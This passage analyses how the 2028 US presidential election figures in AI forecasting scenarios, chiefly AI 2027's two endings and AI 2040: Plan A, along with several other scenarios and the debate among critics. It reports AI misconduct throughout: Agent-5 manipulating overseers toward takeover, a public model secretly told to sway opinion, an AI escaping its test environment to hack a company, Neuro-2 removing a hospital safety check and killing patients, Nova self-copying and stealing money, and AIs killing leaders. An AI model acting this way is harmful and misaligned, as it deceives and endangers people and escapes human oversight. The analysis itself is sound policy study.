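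The race ending doesn't require AI to brainwash anybody. In a box on "superpersuasion," Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that they left it out because they were unsure whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything. They think the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. If they are right, experiments showing that AI can barely change voters' minds would be weak evidence against this ending, in which Agent-5 persuades a few hundred powerful people who rely on it all day. Such experiments would be more relevant to the slowdown ending, which includes a public model and a national campaign.

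Both endings of AI 2027 include a nearly identical passage in which people are losing their jobs, but the AIs in government handle the change so well that the workers are happy to be replaced. Growth soars and politicians become unusually generous. The AI responsible is planning to take over in the race ending and is loyal to the committee in the slowdown ending. An American voter in the autumn of 2028 could not tell from this prosperity which kind of AI was in charge.

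### The decisions and the date of the vote

The table lists the main decisions in *AI 2027* and how long before the 7 November 2028 election each one happens. The last column, which is inferred from the story, shows how much a new president could still change in January 2029.

| Date | Ending | Decision | Who decides | Months before the vote | Still open in January 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
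| February 2027 | Both | Leave OpenBrain in private hands | President | 21 | Overtaken by events |
| October 2027 | Both | Keep using Agent-4 or slow down | Oversight Committee | 13 | No |
| November 2027 | Race | Give Agent-5 more autonomy | OpenBrain, with the committee's approval | 12 | No |
| November 2027 | Race | Turn down China's offer of a pause | President | 12 | No |
| November 2027 | Slowdown | Merge the leading American AI projects | President and company leaders | 12 | Hard to undo |
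| November 2027 | Slowdown | Require the committee's approval for changes to the AIs' rules | Oversight Committee | 12 | Perhaps |
| February 2028 | Slowdown | Race China instead of seeking a deal | President | 9 | Replaced by the July treaty |
| March 2028 | Slowdown | Give both major parties equal access | Oversight Committee | 8 | Too late for this election |
| April 2028 | Slowdown | Continue past Safer-4 despite doubts | OpenBrain | 7 | No |
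| May 2028 | Slowdown | Release a model that secretly promotes AI | Not stated | 6 | Partly |
| By mid-2028 | Race | Bring Agent-5 into the military faster | Military leaders | About 5 | No |
| July 2028 | Slowdown | Agree the treaty and replace the chips | Both governments, on their AIs' advice | 4 | Barely |
| After the election | Slowdown | Keep or give up the committee's power | Oversight Committee | None | Perhaps |

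In the race ending, the election does not meet the first of the five conditions for steering AI development, because the decision is no longer open when the winner takes office. The other four conditions then hardly matter, since even an honest count between two very different candidates would come too late.

The slowdown ending is less clear. By January 2029 superintelligence already exists, so nobody can vote to prevent it. The story mentions no Senate vote on the treaty, and a new president could ordinarily abandon an agreement that only a previous president had made. But Consensus-1 must enforce this one ahead of any future orders, and retraining can't change that. Chip replacement begins in August, should take several months and has reached a significant minority of chips by October. A new president who opposed the treaty might have a few weeks to stop the replacement, or none, before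 the hardware bound future presidents more tightly than the Constitution does.

The candidates differ on who should control the AIs, an important decision that does seem to be open. The Vice President defends the committee, and his opponent wants to put Congress in charge. This gives voters a much better choice than they had in the primaries, when everybody promised the same things.

Voters make the choice with very little information. The Vice President doesn't tell them who sits on the committee or what it can do. They don't know that the treaty has a secret half, or that the AI on their phones has instructions to make them feel better about AI. He says Congress would be too slow, and they can't judge whether speed is still needed, although the treaty he is campaigning on has just removed much of the reason for it.

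How much the winner would control is also uncertain. The committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. If the opponent had won, he would presumably have taken the President's seat and replaced the other officials, giving him about half the votes. He probably could not have handed the AIs over to Congress without persuading some of the executives. He would also have had to wait 74 days between the vote and the inauguration, while the outgoing administration still had a superintelligence and strong reasons to use it.

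In AI 2027, the 2028 ballots are honest and the campaigns have similar help, but the treaty and the public model give the government's side an unfair advantage. An opponent who lost by a few points would have a serious complaint if he learned of it.

The election in the slowdown ending is more than a formality, because voters could have picked a president who wanted to break up the committee's power, and might have if they had known more. Instead, they unknowingly approve an arrangement that two members' votes made possible a year earlier.

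### Who rules afterwards

Life after the election is pleasant for most people. In 2029 they have a basic income, new medicines and a superintelligent adviser on their phones that answers honestly "except on certain topics". The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system, used mostly against real crime, and the AI's skill at public relations defuses much potential dissent. In 2030 the AIs help Chinese protesters overthrow the Communist Party in a bloodless coup, and democratic elections follow. The world then gets a federal government, officially under the United Nations but obviously under American control.

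According to a box called "So who rules the future?", the committee's position in 2028 can't last. It controls the AIs, so it has more power than any government, but it doesn't interfere much with ordinary democratic politics. People will eventually understand how much power it has, partly because cheap AI will help them investigate who runs their country, and they will demand that power back. The committee would then have to give it up or use the AIs to end democracy.

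According to the box, both outcomes are plausible. In the hopeful one, some committee members want power widely shared and tell Congress or the press about colleagues who are plotting against democracy. A divided committee can't turn all the AIs against Congress, so Congress can demand control, and power might spread from there to the public. A footnote adds that if some members of Congress tried to keep the power for themselves, others might delay them until the next election, when the public would vote. This is the clearest case in *AI 2027* of an election that would affect who controls AI, and that election would come after 2028.

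In the other outcome, ambitious members seize power, and buy off or purge colleagues who object. Some might act from fear that, in a more open world, superintelligent investigators could find out what they did during their rise. They would also have the easiest route to power in history, since a superintelligence could find them a plan with a very low risk of failure, possibly one without violence.

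According to AI 2027, Safer-4 would already have foreseen all this, so the main struggle probably happened inside the committee in 2028. By 2030 the members know whether their hold on power is stable, even if outsiders don't. In the September debate, the Vice President's opponent is asking the public to decide who should control the AIs, but the people who control them may be deciding that in private.

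The box on power grabs describes what a successful seizure might look like. A military coup is the easiest to imagine, once armies of robots take orders from whoever controls the AIs. An executive could also take power politically by replacing subordinates with loyal AIs, getting expert AI advice on alliances and campaigns, and denying rivals the same help. The result could be a "superficial democracy" that still holds elections, but in which the AIs fake the results or sway voters so well that they don't need to. Election observers might detect faked results by checking the count, but the count would not reveal that AIs had manipulated voters.

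The would-be rulers might sincerely believe they support democracy. In a footnote, a president justifies taking control of the AIs by pointing out that nobody voted for the CEO who runs them now. He plans to start with an executive order and work out a longer-term solution later.

The same box suggests three safeguards. AIs should follow public principles when they give political advice. Broad groups of people should share certain capabilities, so that no faction has much better ones. People should use the most powerful capabilities only while many others are watching. The 2028 campaign does fairly well on sharing, at least between the two main parties. The committee's logs allow some monitoring, but only by the committee. The campaign fails on public principles, because nobody outside knows what the public model has been told to do.

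AI 2027 says in a footnote to its box on who rules that the committee would be subverting democracy if it hid its power and permanently kept people from using truly honest superintelligent AIs, even if it left the elections alone. By that test, the secret instructions of May 2028 are a step toward subverting democracy, though not a permanent one.

### Critics and the authors' reply

Marcus called AI 2027 a work of fiction and wished that people would take it less seriously. Kokotajlo and his co-authors admit that the task they set themselves is impossible, but argue that it is still worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a war over Taiwan. Writing a concrete story forces people to notice problems that abstract arguments leave out. Kokotajlo's team also asked critics to write competing scenarios and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best.

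Marcus's criticism is more justified for the campaign than for the technical forecast. The scenario's research supplements cover timelines, takeoff, computing power, security and the goals AIs might develop, but not politics. The role-playing exercises may have informed the campaign scenes, but nothing explains why the Vice President recovers to a five-point lead instead of losing by ten. The scenes are useful for the questions they raise, such as who gets access to the AI, but should carry little weight as a forecast of the election result.

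Another objection is that *AI 2027* assumes a single leading company, whereas at the start of 2026 several American companies were competing closely for first place. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later scenario that starts from the world of *AI 2027*, gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind at the start of 2027. It also drops the assumption that a misaligned Agent-4 will let OpenBrain shut it down. Both changes make the slowdown ending politically harder. A committee inside one company could not slow down the others, and the President would have to restrain three companies at once, in the months when the primary campaigns are starting. One reader pointed out that the later scenario still assumes a competent US government.

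It is also odd that Agent-4 loses the committee's vote in the slowdown ending, when its successor easily manipulates the same committee a month later in the race ending. Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, and the committee might have decided to restrict it before it could react. Still, if the manipulation in the race ending is convincing, the slowdown vote depends partly on luck.

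Other critics worry less about whether the slowdown ending is realistic than about what it seems to recommend, since a politician who read it quickly might take it for a plan. In this supposedly good ending, a president uses emergency powers to merge the industry, an unelected committee controls a superintelligence, and the government secretly uses AI to improve the public's mood before an election.

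AI 2027 responds to this in two boxes. In one, Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, although slowing down was a better choice than racing. In the other, they say that neither ending is a recommendation and that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could align the AIs. The slowdown ending describes how humanity might muddle through by luck, hard work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They say Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it, and they asked the companies to publish scenarios of their own.

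Their later recommendations support the reply. Axios reported that these would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. The slowdown ending does nearly the reverse, since it puts half of the world's AI computing into one project and keeps its governance secret. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Their summary is harsher than the box on who rules, which leaves some chance that power returns to the public.

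Saying that an ending is not a recommendation answers only the critics who took it for one. The stated goal of *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, so it is still fair to ask whether a real committee would share its AI with the opposition, or whether a vague answer at a town hall would satisfy the public so easily.

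## The election in AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a new scenario, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". The announcement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, described it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The group had told critics that neither ending of its earlier scenario, AI 2027, was a recommendation. The new scenario centres on a US-China deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

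Thomas Larsen, who earlier founded the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, led the project and had the final say on its content. The 90-page scenario is divided into yearly chapters, which Hamamoto (2026) summarised for a Japanese AI consultancy in *What Is AI 2040?*. He explains that the authors recommend carrying out the plan and predict what would happen if governments did. The 2028 election campaign takes place before anyone has started on the plan, so it is mostly a guess about American politics, but the winner's decision to pursue a deal is what the authors want a real president to do.

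### A law that changes little

In the 2027 chapter, 165 million American workers share the economy with millions of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. AI doesn't yet do its own research, though the companies are getting closer, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. Congress notices and passes an AI Transparency Act. According to an unsigned summary of *AI 2040*, the act requires companies to report model specifications and to limit the gap between the AIs they use internally and those they release.

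Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, told the legal publication Lawfare in August that the act matters but "doesn't really change the situation", because the companies are still racing. That makes sense for reporting rules, but a strict limit on the gap would do much more. A company that wasn't ready to release its best model would have to stop using it for research, which is where runaway self-improvement would begin. The limit in the scenario must therefore be loose or easy to evade.

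### AI as the main issue of 2028

In the scenario, the data centres under construction by 2028 cost twice the US military budget, and most white-collar work involves managing AI agents. AI is the biggest issue in the presidential race. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his team wasn't confident about this, but that even if growth slowed, AI companies would be the largest in the world by then. Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, doubts that Plan A is viable but fully agrees that AI will dominate the election.

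Both men infer what voters will care about from the size of the industry. That is rather weak evidence, and Kokotajlo's team has misjudged public attention to AI before.

Power also becomes concentrated in the president and a few technology chief executives. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that if all the leading companies are in one country, its government can nationalise them, and then "one man controls all the AIs". Congress and the Supreme Court would struggle to check a president's AIs without knowing how the developers trained them or what instructions they follow. The winner of the 2028 election will inherit this power. Under Plan A, the winner would give much of it away by letting companies in other countries catch up.

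People keep asking both candidates what they will do about AI, and the candidates "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail", according to a line from the scenario that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project announcement. The campaign is livelier than the one in AI 2027, where every major candidate promises to beat China while staying safe.

### The plans open to the candidates

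A flowchart in the scenario shows the policies that the candidates and the sitting president debate in 2028. Its first question is whether to race through an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI faster and faster, before China can do the same. Answering yes, or that there is no choice, leads to Plan D, C or B, while answering no leads to Plan A or Plan S, which both involve a deal with China.

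| Plan | What the president does | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | Makes a deal with China that lets each side inspect the other | 72% | 3–15% |
| B, fight China | Merges the big US labs under presidential control and sabotages China's AI | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+, domestic regulation | Slows US companies by law, without sabotage or a deal | 45% | 8–25% |
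| C, burn the lead | Leaves it to the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D, race | Promises light regulation and victory over China | 25% | 25–50% |
| S, shut it all down | Seeks a worldwide moratorium on building superintelligence | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

The figures come from a supplement by Eli Lifland, which Hamamoto summarises. The takeover column gives Lifland's medians, and the last column shows the range across five of the six authors. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The supplement added C+ as a variant of Plan C, so the candidates' flowchart has only five plans.

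*AI 2040: Plan A* refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for Plan C and to the race ending for Plan D.

In Plan A, the US lets Chinese inspectors into American data centres. A candidate running on Plan A would have to defend this in a televised debate, and the opponent would focus on it. In Plan C, the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments, but the talks fail because China insists on checking compliance itself and the US won't let its inspectors in.

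Plan A's second disadvantage in a campaign is that it is hard to sum up in a slogan, as Kokotajlo told Lawfare. He tried "verified slowdown" and "transparent, cautious scale-up". Plans D and S are much easier to campaign on. In the Plan S chapter, a new president has a simpler message: "We do not need to build god". If both candidates keep looking for more dramatic ideas, they seem more likely to end up with a shutdown or a fight with China than with a system of mutual inspections.

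The AI Futures Project said in replies to readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The group also conceded that Plan S is simpler, and so harder for well-meaning regulators to get wrong. It still prefers Plan A because it expects a shutdown deal to collapse within about a decade, and the race would then start again with less safety research done.

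### Whether voters choose the plan

AI 2040: Plan A leaves the winner ambiguous. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that whoever wins will carry out the policy they argued for in the debates, so the winner in the main story must have campaigned on a deal with China. In 2029 the new president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes international cooperation. Beijing, worried about job losses, rogue AI and what the US might do to it with superintelligence, accepts. Both countries pause new training runs while inspectors track down the chips, and by the end of the year most of the world has joined.

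Scott Alexander, who rewrote some sections but isn't credited as an author, attributes the deal to the president's wisdom, whereas Kokotajlo attributes it to voters. In Alexander's account, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), several frightening AI incidents convince the government that it has no control over the situation, and then a "hypothetical wise statesman president" proposes the deal. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reads the scenario as having candidates float bold agendas in 2028, one of which is put into practice in 2029.

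These accounts are compatible, since a candidate could campaign on the deal because of the incidents. But they differ on how much the election mattered. In Kokotajlo's, the winner has a mandate, and a different winner would have followed a different plan. In Alexander's, a sensible president might have adopted the plan even without a mandate. Kokotajlo's is the better guide, since he is an author and was asked about the election, but it leaves out the losing candidate's platform. If both candidates argued for a deal with China, the election didn't decide whether to pursue one.

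Larsen and his co-authors probably had good reason not to name a winner or a party, since they want both parties to read the scenario. But this means they never have to show how a candidate would beat an opponent who attacked the plan.

Of the five conditions for an election to steer AI development, the scenario best meets the second, that the candidates differ. Voters can at least hear about several different futures. It also meets the first, that the decision is still open, but only because of its dates. If nobody intervenes, AI takes over coding in early 2030, a year after the inauguration. Larsen chose 2030 because it was his median forecast when the project started. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026, an intelligence explosion would probably have started before the first primary, so the candidates' debate over how to prevent it would come too late.

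It is less clear that voters would know enough to choose. They might understand the difference between racing and stopping, but choosing among Plans A, B and C would require a view on how likely each is to end in disaster. Even the authors disagree on that. For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 70%, while their co-author Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20%.

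The winner would also have less control than a debate promise suggests, since China could refuse. A pause on all new training runs goes further than any president has tried to go under existing law, so the new president would probably need Congress to act within weeks of the inauguration, or have to hope that the companies cooperate.

The fairness of the election also depends on the AI companies. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare the example of a chatbot with 100 million American users that secretly helps its owner's favourite candidate. Plan A would make nearly all AI research public so that outsiders can see what developers have trained into their models. But this rule depends on the outcome of the 2028 election and does not take effect until 2030, so voters in 2028 are protected only by the weak 2027 act.

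### The wise president

Alexander acknowledges the scenario's main assumption, which is that America has extra foresight and makes only good choices, by what he calls "narrative fiat". Other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that suits them. The exercise is meant to test whether a good plan would work against realistic opponents, so it can't also show whether Americans would elect someone who would follow the plan.

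An Astral Codex Ten reader objected that an America making only good decisions is so unrealistic that smaller problems don't matter. The reader also argued that only a right-wing president could make the deal, just as only Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China. This argument has some merit, since a Republican would be better protected against the charge of being soft on Beijing. But Nixon won in 1968 without promising to open relations. If the comparison holds, the president most able to make the deal is one who didn't campaign on it, which makes Kokotajlo's version, in which voters choose the plan, less likely.

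Alexander writes that political will could come from AI forecasting tools, which the authors hope will become trusted advisers to voters, politicians and the press, and convince them that good policies will work. But this would happen in the 2030s, when AIs are about as good as top human experts. It might help a president defend the plan in 2036, but it can't help anybody get elected in 2028. For 2028 Alexander relies on fear, and he cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change comes in crises and follows whichever plan is ready. On this view, Plan A doesn't need to win an election as long as somebody in power has it at hand when something goes badly wrong.

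Mowshowitz similarly replies to people who think the politics naive that politics often looks hopeless until the reasons for change become compelling, and then things change quickly. His example is COVID, when governments shut down much of the economy and handed out trillions in cash, measures that would have sounded absurd in January 2020. COVID shows how quickly policy can change, but it is less encouraging about whether voters get to choose the change, because no American had voted on lockdowns before they began.

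Some of the objections concern other countries' voters. Under the plan, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the US builds its own in Mongolia, so that each side can easily seize or destroy the other's if the deal breaks down. Kyle Corbitt, a critic Mowshowitz quotes, can't see Canadian voters allowing thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because it is a soft target. Mowshowitz thinks this problem isn't especially hard if the money is good. He may be underestimating it, because a Canadian government would also have to win elections.

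Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario before publication, criticised what he called its selective optimism, saying that readers struggle to tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that sorts them. Another critique, by Algorism, argues that conduct is the weakest link and that the technology is sounder. It also notes that Plan A asks critics to compare it with real alternatives and not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody faces hard choices. That comparison is a reasonable way to judge whether Plan A is a good idea, but it doesn't help determine whether a candidate could win on it.

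### If the government takes over the companies

The reader who quoted the campaign line thought AI 2040: Plan A missed the most likely outcome, a government takeover of the AI companies. If AI is the main issue and voters dislike AI companies, the reader argued, each candidate will try to outdo the other, and the simplest proposal, nationalisation, will win. The reader pointed out that the US has nationalised businesses before and once banned alcohol outright, and doubted that a government that believed superintelligence was coming would leave it in private hands.

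AI 2040: Plan A does include a government takeover of the labs. In Plan B, the big American labs merge into one project under the president's ultimate control. But Plan B combines the takeover with sabotage of China, so no candidate in the flowchart offers a takeover followed by a deal, which might be the most popular combination.

Kokotajlo objects to nationalisation because it puts one person in charge of all the AIs. He told Rodriguez and Cox that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails here, because a president can't use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, while superintelligence would be extremely effective in "internal political struggles". He saw a very real chance that the US would stop being a democracy. This is a strong argument against nationalisation, but a much weaker reason to expect that candidates won't propose it, since voters may dislike chief executives more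 than they fear presidents.

A takeover might also be compatible with much of Plan A. Chinese inspectors could visit a government data centre as easily as a private one. The president could then slow AI progress as the plan proposes, but with the concentration of power it is supposed to prevent. Larsen and his co-authors want many companies in many countries partly for this reason, but a new president with a mandate to do something about AI could easily keep the slowdown and drop the protections against concentrated power.

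### Keeping the deal after 2028

A deal made in 2029 has to last eleven years, through the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. None of the later chapter titles Hamamoto lists is about an election. But a president first elected in 2028 cannot serve past January 2037, so at least one new president, quite possibly from the other party, has to accept the deal.

Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. He notes that the START and New START nuclear arms treaties lasted for decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely made it two years. The Senate never approved the Iran agreement, and Donald Trump, who had campaigned against it, withdrew in 2018. The Senate did approve New START, which outlasted Trump's first term. This suggests that the president elected in 2028 should try to get two-thirds of the Senate behind Plan A, though that would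 be far harder than winning the election.

The plan gives later presidents reasons to stay in the deal. If one of them abandoned it, the US could lose every data centre built under the deal, and Kokotajlo expects this would crash the economy. A candidate who wanted to leave in 2036 would also be putting voters' income at risk. In 2032 the government starts paying every American adult a citizen's dividend of $45,000 a year, funded by fees on computing power and robots, and the dividend reaches about $1 million by 2035.

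The deal is probably weakest in 2032, when the dividend is only beginning and Americans have put up with three years of foreign inspectors. The dividend also depends on extraordinary growth, including about 50% in 2032 alone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that he doubted there was a realistic scenario with such growth that "isn't really science fantasy". If he is right, the dividend would be much smaller, and far fewer voters would have a strong reason to defend the deal.

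Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he expects political factions to be "totally destroyed and rebuilt" by 2037, when only 8% of Americans still have jobs. Today's party labels may not mean much by then, and it is hard to predict whether new parties would keep a deal made in 2029.

In 2040 the world begins to hand power to AIs that researchers have found trustworthy. Alexander says the AIs would take over what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, including control of nuclear weapons, while the president still made ordinary policy. If a leader tried to launch the missiles in a coup, the AIs would refuse. Eventually, according to Hamamoto, humans couldn't shut the whole system down. Americans could still change their government after that, but no later election could undo the handover. 2040 is a presidential election year, and the handover would be a far bigger question for that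 campaign than anything the candidates argue about in 2028.

### The odds since publication

Kokotajlo put the chance of Plan A at 15% when the scenario came out. By the Lawfare interview on 3 August, he had raised it to 18% and cut his estimate for Plan D, the race, from 30% to 20%. The main reason was a July incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies then signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Kokotajlo was encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the letter.

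He has also changed his mind about the order of events. He told Lawfare that he might regret writing a scenario in which nothing important happens until there is a deal with China. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first, because there is plenty of demand for that at home and China would be more likely to join a system that already worked. On 5 August the AI Futures Project published four tentative options:

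- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally
- minimum shares of computing power for serving customers (say 70%) and for safety work that outsiders can see (say 25%)
- a cap on the capability of the AIs that companies may use to automate research
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce

This order would make the election easier for a candidate who wanted to slow AI down. A promise to make the AI companies slow down would appeal to voters more than a message about inspectors from Beijing, although an opponent would answer that China will race ahead. Kokotajlo's team replies that slowing American labs also slows Chinese ones, which learn much from American models. Congress could also pass such a law before November 2028, so the plan would depend less on who wins.

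On 30 September Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee. He recommended much more transparency and cutting the share of computing power that the leading labs use for AI research from about half to roughly 10%. He also repeated his estimate of a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. If that happens, the winner of the election will take office too late to begin Plan A on schedule.

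## Elections in other scenarios and in tabletop exercises

Several other scenarios run through 2028, but most either leave out the election or give it less space than *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A* do. The election result changes what happens with AI in only a few of them.

### Elections that change something

Rudolf Laine's *A history of the future, 2025-2040* (2025) has the most detailed elections. Unlike most scenario writers, Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, includes the real parties and Donald Trump. In his story, AI is a minor issue in the 2026 midterms. Companies have almost stopped hiring programmers, but this hurts a small group of young people who seldom vote.

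By 2028 AI still hasn't cost many voters their jobs, though office workers expect it to. The Democrats split between centrist technocrats and populists who attack AI, and the populists do better. Their main proposal is a law requiring companies and government offices to keep humans "in the loop" for many decisions. Critics reply that people would be paid to approve whatever the AI had done. The cleverer supporters agree and say that is the purpose, since it would move the country gently toward a basic income it can't yet afford. The Republicans call it a jobs programme for Democratic voters and win the presidency thanks to a strong economy.

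The parties differ on AI, but the economy decides the result, much as Achen and Bartels would expect. A Democratic win might still have mattered, since the European Union passes a milder version of the law and AI spreads more slowly there. The vote has little effect on how fast the companies improve their systems. In late 2027 Anthropic tells Trump and other officials that it has built AGI, and they don't see why this model is special. Laine gives no candidate a policy on the matter. After the inauguration the new administration cuts some spending and drops a plan for an American competitor to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

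The 2032 election matters more. In the few months before it, robots directly replace about 100,000 workers, and influencers spread fear with clips of robot demonstrations. The Democrats promise more protected jobs in government, schools and law, plus retraining for manual workers, many of whom don't want a ceremonial post in a bureaucracy. The Republicans narrowly keep the White House by campaigning on the PROSPER Act, which they pass in 2033. It bars robot makers from selling consumer services directly. Instead, ordinary Americans can borrow from the government, buy a few robots and apply for a licence to hire them out in one territory, usually a state legislative district. Laine imagines a man in Prescott, Arizona, who buys ten plumbing robots and does almost no work himself, but is officially a small-business owner and not on welfare.

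Voters in 2032 have a real choice about a visible issue, and the winner carries it out, but the choice is only about who profits from robots. The politicians and billionaires at the top already agree that the US must build robots faster than China, and neither party proposes slowing down. The act also does less for ordinary people than promised, because well-connected families soon get most of the local licences.

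By the late 2030s this elite begins to feel that its position doesn't depend on the public. Voters can still get things that require very little of the elite. In 2036, for example, outrage over atrocities in Venezuela leads the president to overthrow the government there, which by then takes the press of a button.

Laine's story leaves room for an important election in 2032 only because AI progress affects the world slowly. AIs that do AI research must wait for expensive experiments and don't seem vastly better than people at judging which ideas to try. One reader disagreed and calculated that superintelligence would follow within a year of the events Laine puts in 2027 and 2028, several years before the argument about plumbing robots.

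The vote looks even more decisive in a scenario by New Consensus, a progressive American think tank. An AI bubble bursts, banks fail, and millions of people lose their jobs to AI during the hottest summer on record. The Democratic candidates offer modest reforms, the Republicans talk about the border, and voters choose Park, an outsider from General Motors.

Outsiders sometimes win, as Trump did in 2016, but he took over a major party first. An outsider would need a major party even more under the rules of AI 2027, where only the two main parties get help from the best AI. New Consensus wants the government to lead a large economic mobilisation, so a president with a fresh mandate and few obligations to either party's leaders suits its purpose. Like the deal in AI 2040, Park's victory is better evidence of what the writers want than of how Americans would vote.

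### Public pressure without a vote

In some scenarios the public influences AI policy between elections. One is *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the AI Futures Project's story about rival companies. It continues past 2028 but has no election, party or campaign.

In mid-2027 an AI called Neuro-2 updates the software that dispenses drugs in a hospital network. It removes a safety check to make the program faster, knowing that this could cause overdoses, and four intensive-care patients die. People are already angry about unemployment, and protests break out in several states. Congress then passes a long-debated bill that requires AI companies to hand their best models to the Department of Energy for security tests and authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

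The story includes only one law. After a whistleblower's leak in October, the President acts through executive powers. He orders the AIs of two rival companies to test each other, shuts down OpenBrain's dangerous model, and uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor. A few congressional committees see the full test report, and the public gets a redacted version.

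One commenter thought that even this gave the public too much credit. The commenter expected four hospital deaths to be in the news for a day and thought it might take about 10,000 to shift opinion, after which politicians would probably choose the wrong policy anyway. This is a serious objection to the scenario, because without the hospital deaths the government would have been less ready to react to the leak.

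*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contains five scenarios, each with two endings. One of them, "Diplomacy", describes a smaller accident with larger effects. In late 2027, an AI agent named Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, mostly through scams. The public is frightened, and the President, "following his political instincts", asks American companies to pause new releases. The 2028 primaries are only weeks away, so the coming election seems to influence his decision, though the scenario doesn't mention it. Development resumes in mid-2028, a few months before the general election.

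"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written in early 2026 by Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, with Alap Shah, is presented as a memo from June 2028, a few months before the presidential election. According to Fortune (2026), unemployment in the memo is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index is down 38%, because AI has replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has collapsed. Politicians in Washington argue over help for displaced workers while the slump gets worse. None of the section headings that Askwho Casts AI lists for its audio version is about an election.

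The memo is set five months before a presidential election, so it is strange that politics stays in the background. Its unemployment rate of 10.2% was last seen in the US in July 2020, four months before Trump lost. Investors would want to know which party was likely to win and whether it planned to tax AI. The omission makes sense because the memo is meant to warn about a chain of bad investments. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the market dip that followed the memo as perhaps the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, then published a rebuttal using current economic data, so the unemployment figure is in dispute.

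### Elections that come too late

*The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' web edition of the five European scenarios, has new American presidents in three of its ten endings but no election campaigns. In one ending of the "Plateau" scenario, criminals misuse freely downloadable AI models, and the US, the EU and China hurriedly ban the publication of powerful models by the middle of 2028. The newly elected American president then calls AI crime "the new frontier of terrorism". The main law is already in force by then, so the election seems to change only the political rhetoric.

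In "Diplomacy", the timing is much better for an election to matter. In February 2029, a few weeks after Trump's successor would have taken office, a safety-minded company asks the American and Chinese governments to ban AI models above a certain level of ability. The President's advisers are deeply divided between those who fear AI and those who fear China, and he agrees with Beijing to stop companies from releasing more capable models, though not from developing them. A different election winner might easily have made a different deal, but the story includes no change of president at this point.

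Both endings of "Diplomacy" mention a new president, but at odd times. In the first, a "newly elected" president celebrates a safety breakthrough in about the spring of 2030, well over a year after the vote. In the second, a "newly inaugurated" president takes office by July 2031, when the only way to become president would be to succeed one who had died, resigned or been removed. The second president's administration, after a meeting with the chief executive of the leading AI company, allows a year-long trial of the restricted systems inside government data centres, and China does the same within days. The scenario illustrates how a new president could reopen a predecessor's deal, which is also a danger for Plan A, but it doesn't describe any role for voters.

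In one ending of "Take-off", elections are purely a formality. In early 2032, AIs with goals of their own use bird-sized drones to kill dozens of political and business leaders. Countries hold emergency elections, and every new leader wants to build robots much faster, as the AIs do. The voting may be honest, but the AIs have removed or threatened anyone who might have offered an alternative. The scenario gets a detail wrong for the US, where the law doesn't provide for emergency presidential elections and the vice president would take over.

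### The year 2028 without an election

Several scenarios cover November 2028 without mentioning the presidential election, even when their events would dominate a campaign. In "Arms race", another of the Centre for Future Generations scenarios, China offers in July 2028 to pause military AI. The US refuses because it can't verify the pause, and a month later China either invades or blockades Taiwan, depending on the ending. Earlier in the story, Congress holds hearings on a secret government AI project and learns almost nothing, and protests demanding openness have little effect.

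In "Take-off", the leading American company releases an AI called Pantheon in November 2028, the month of the presidential election. Pantheon is better than people at persuasion, and it has already persuaded the company's chief executive to release it, as the President wanted. Whether the release came before or after election day, 7 November, would matter a great deal to both campaigns, but the scenario doesn't give the date.

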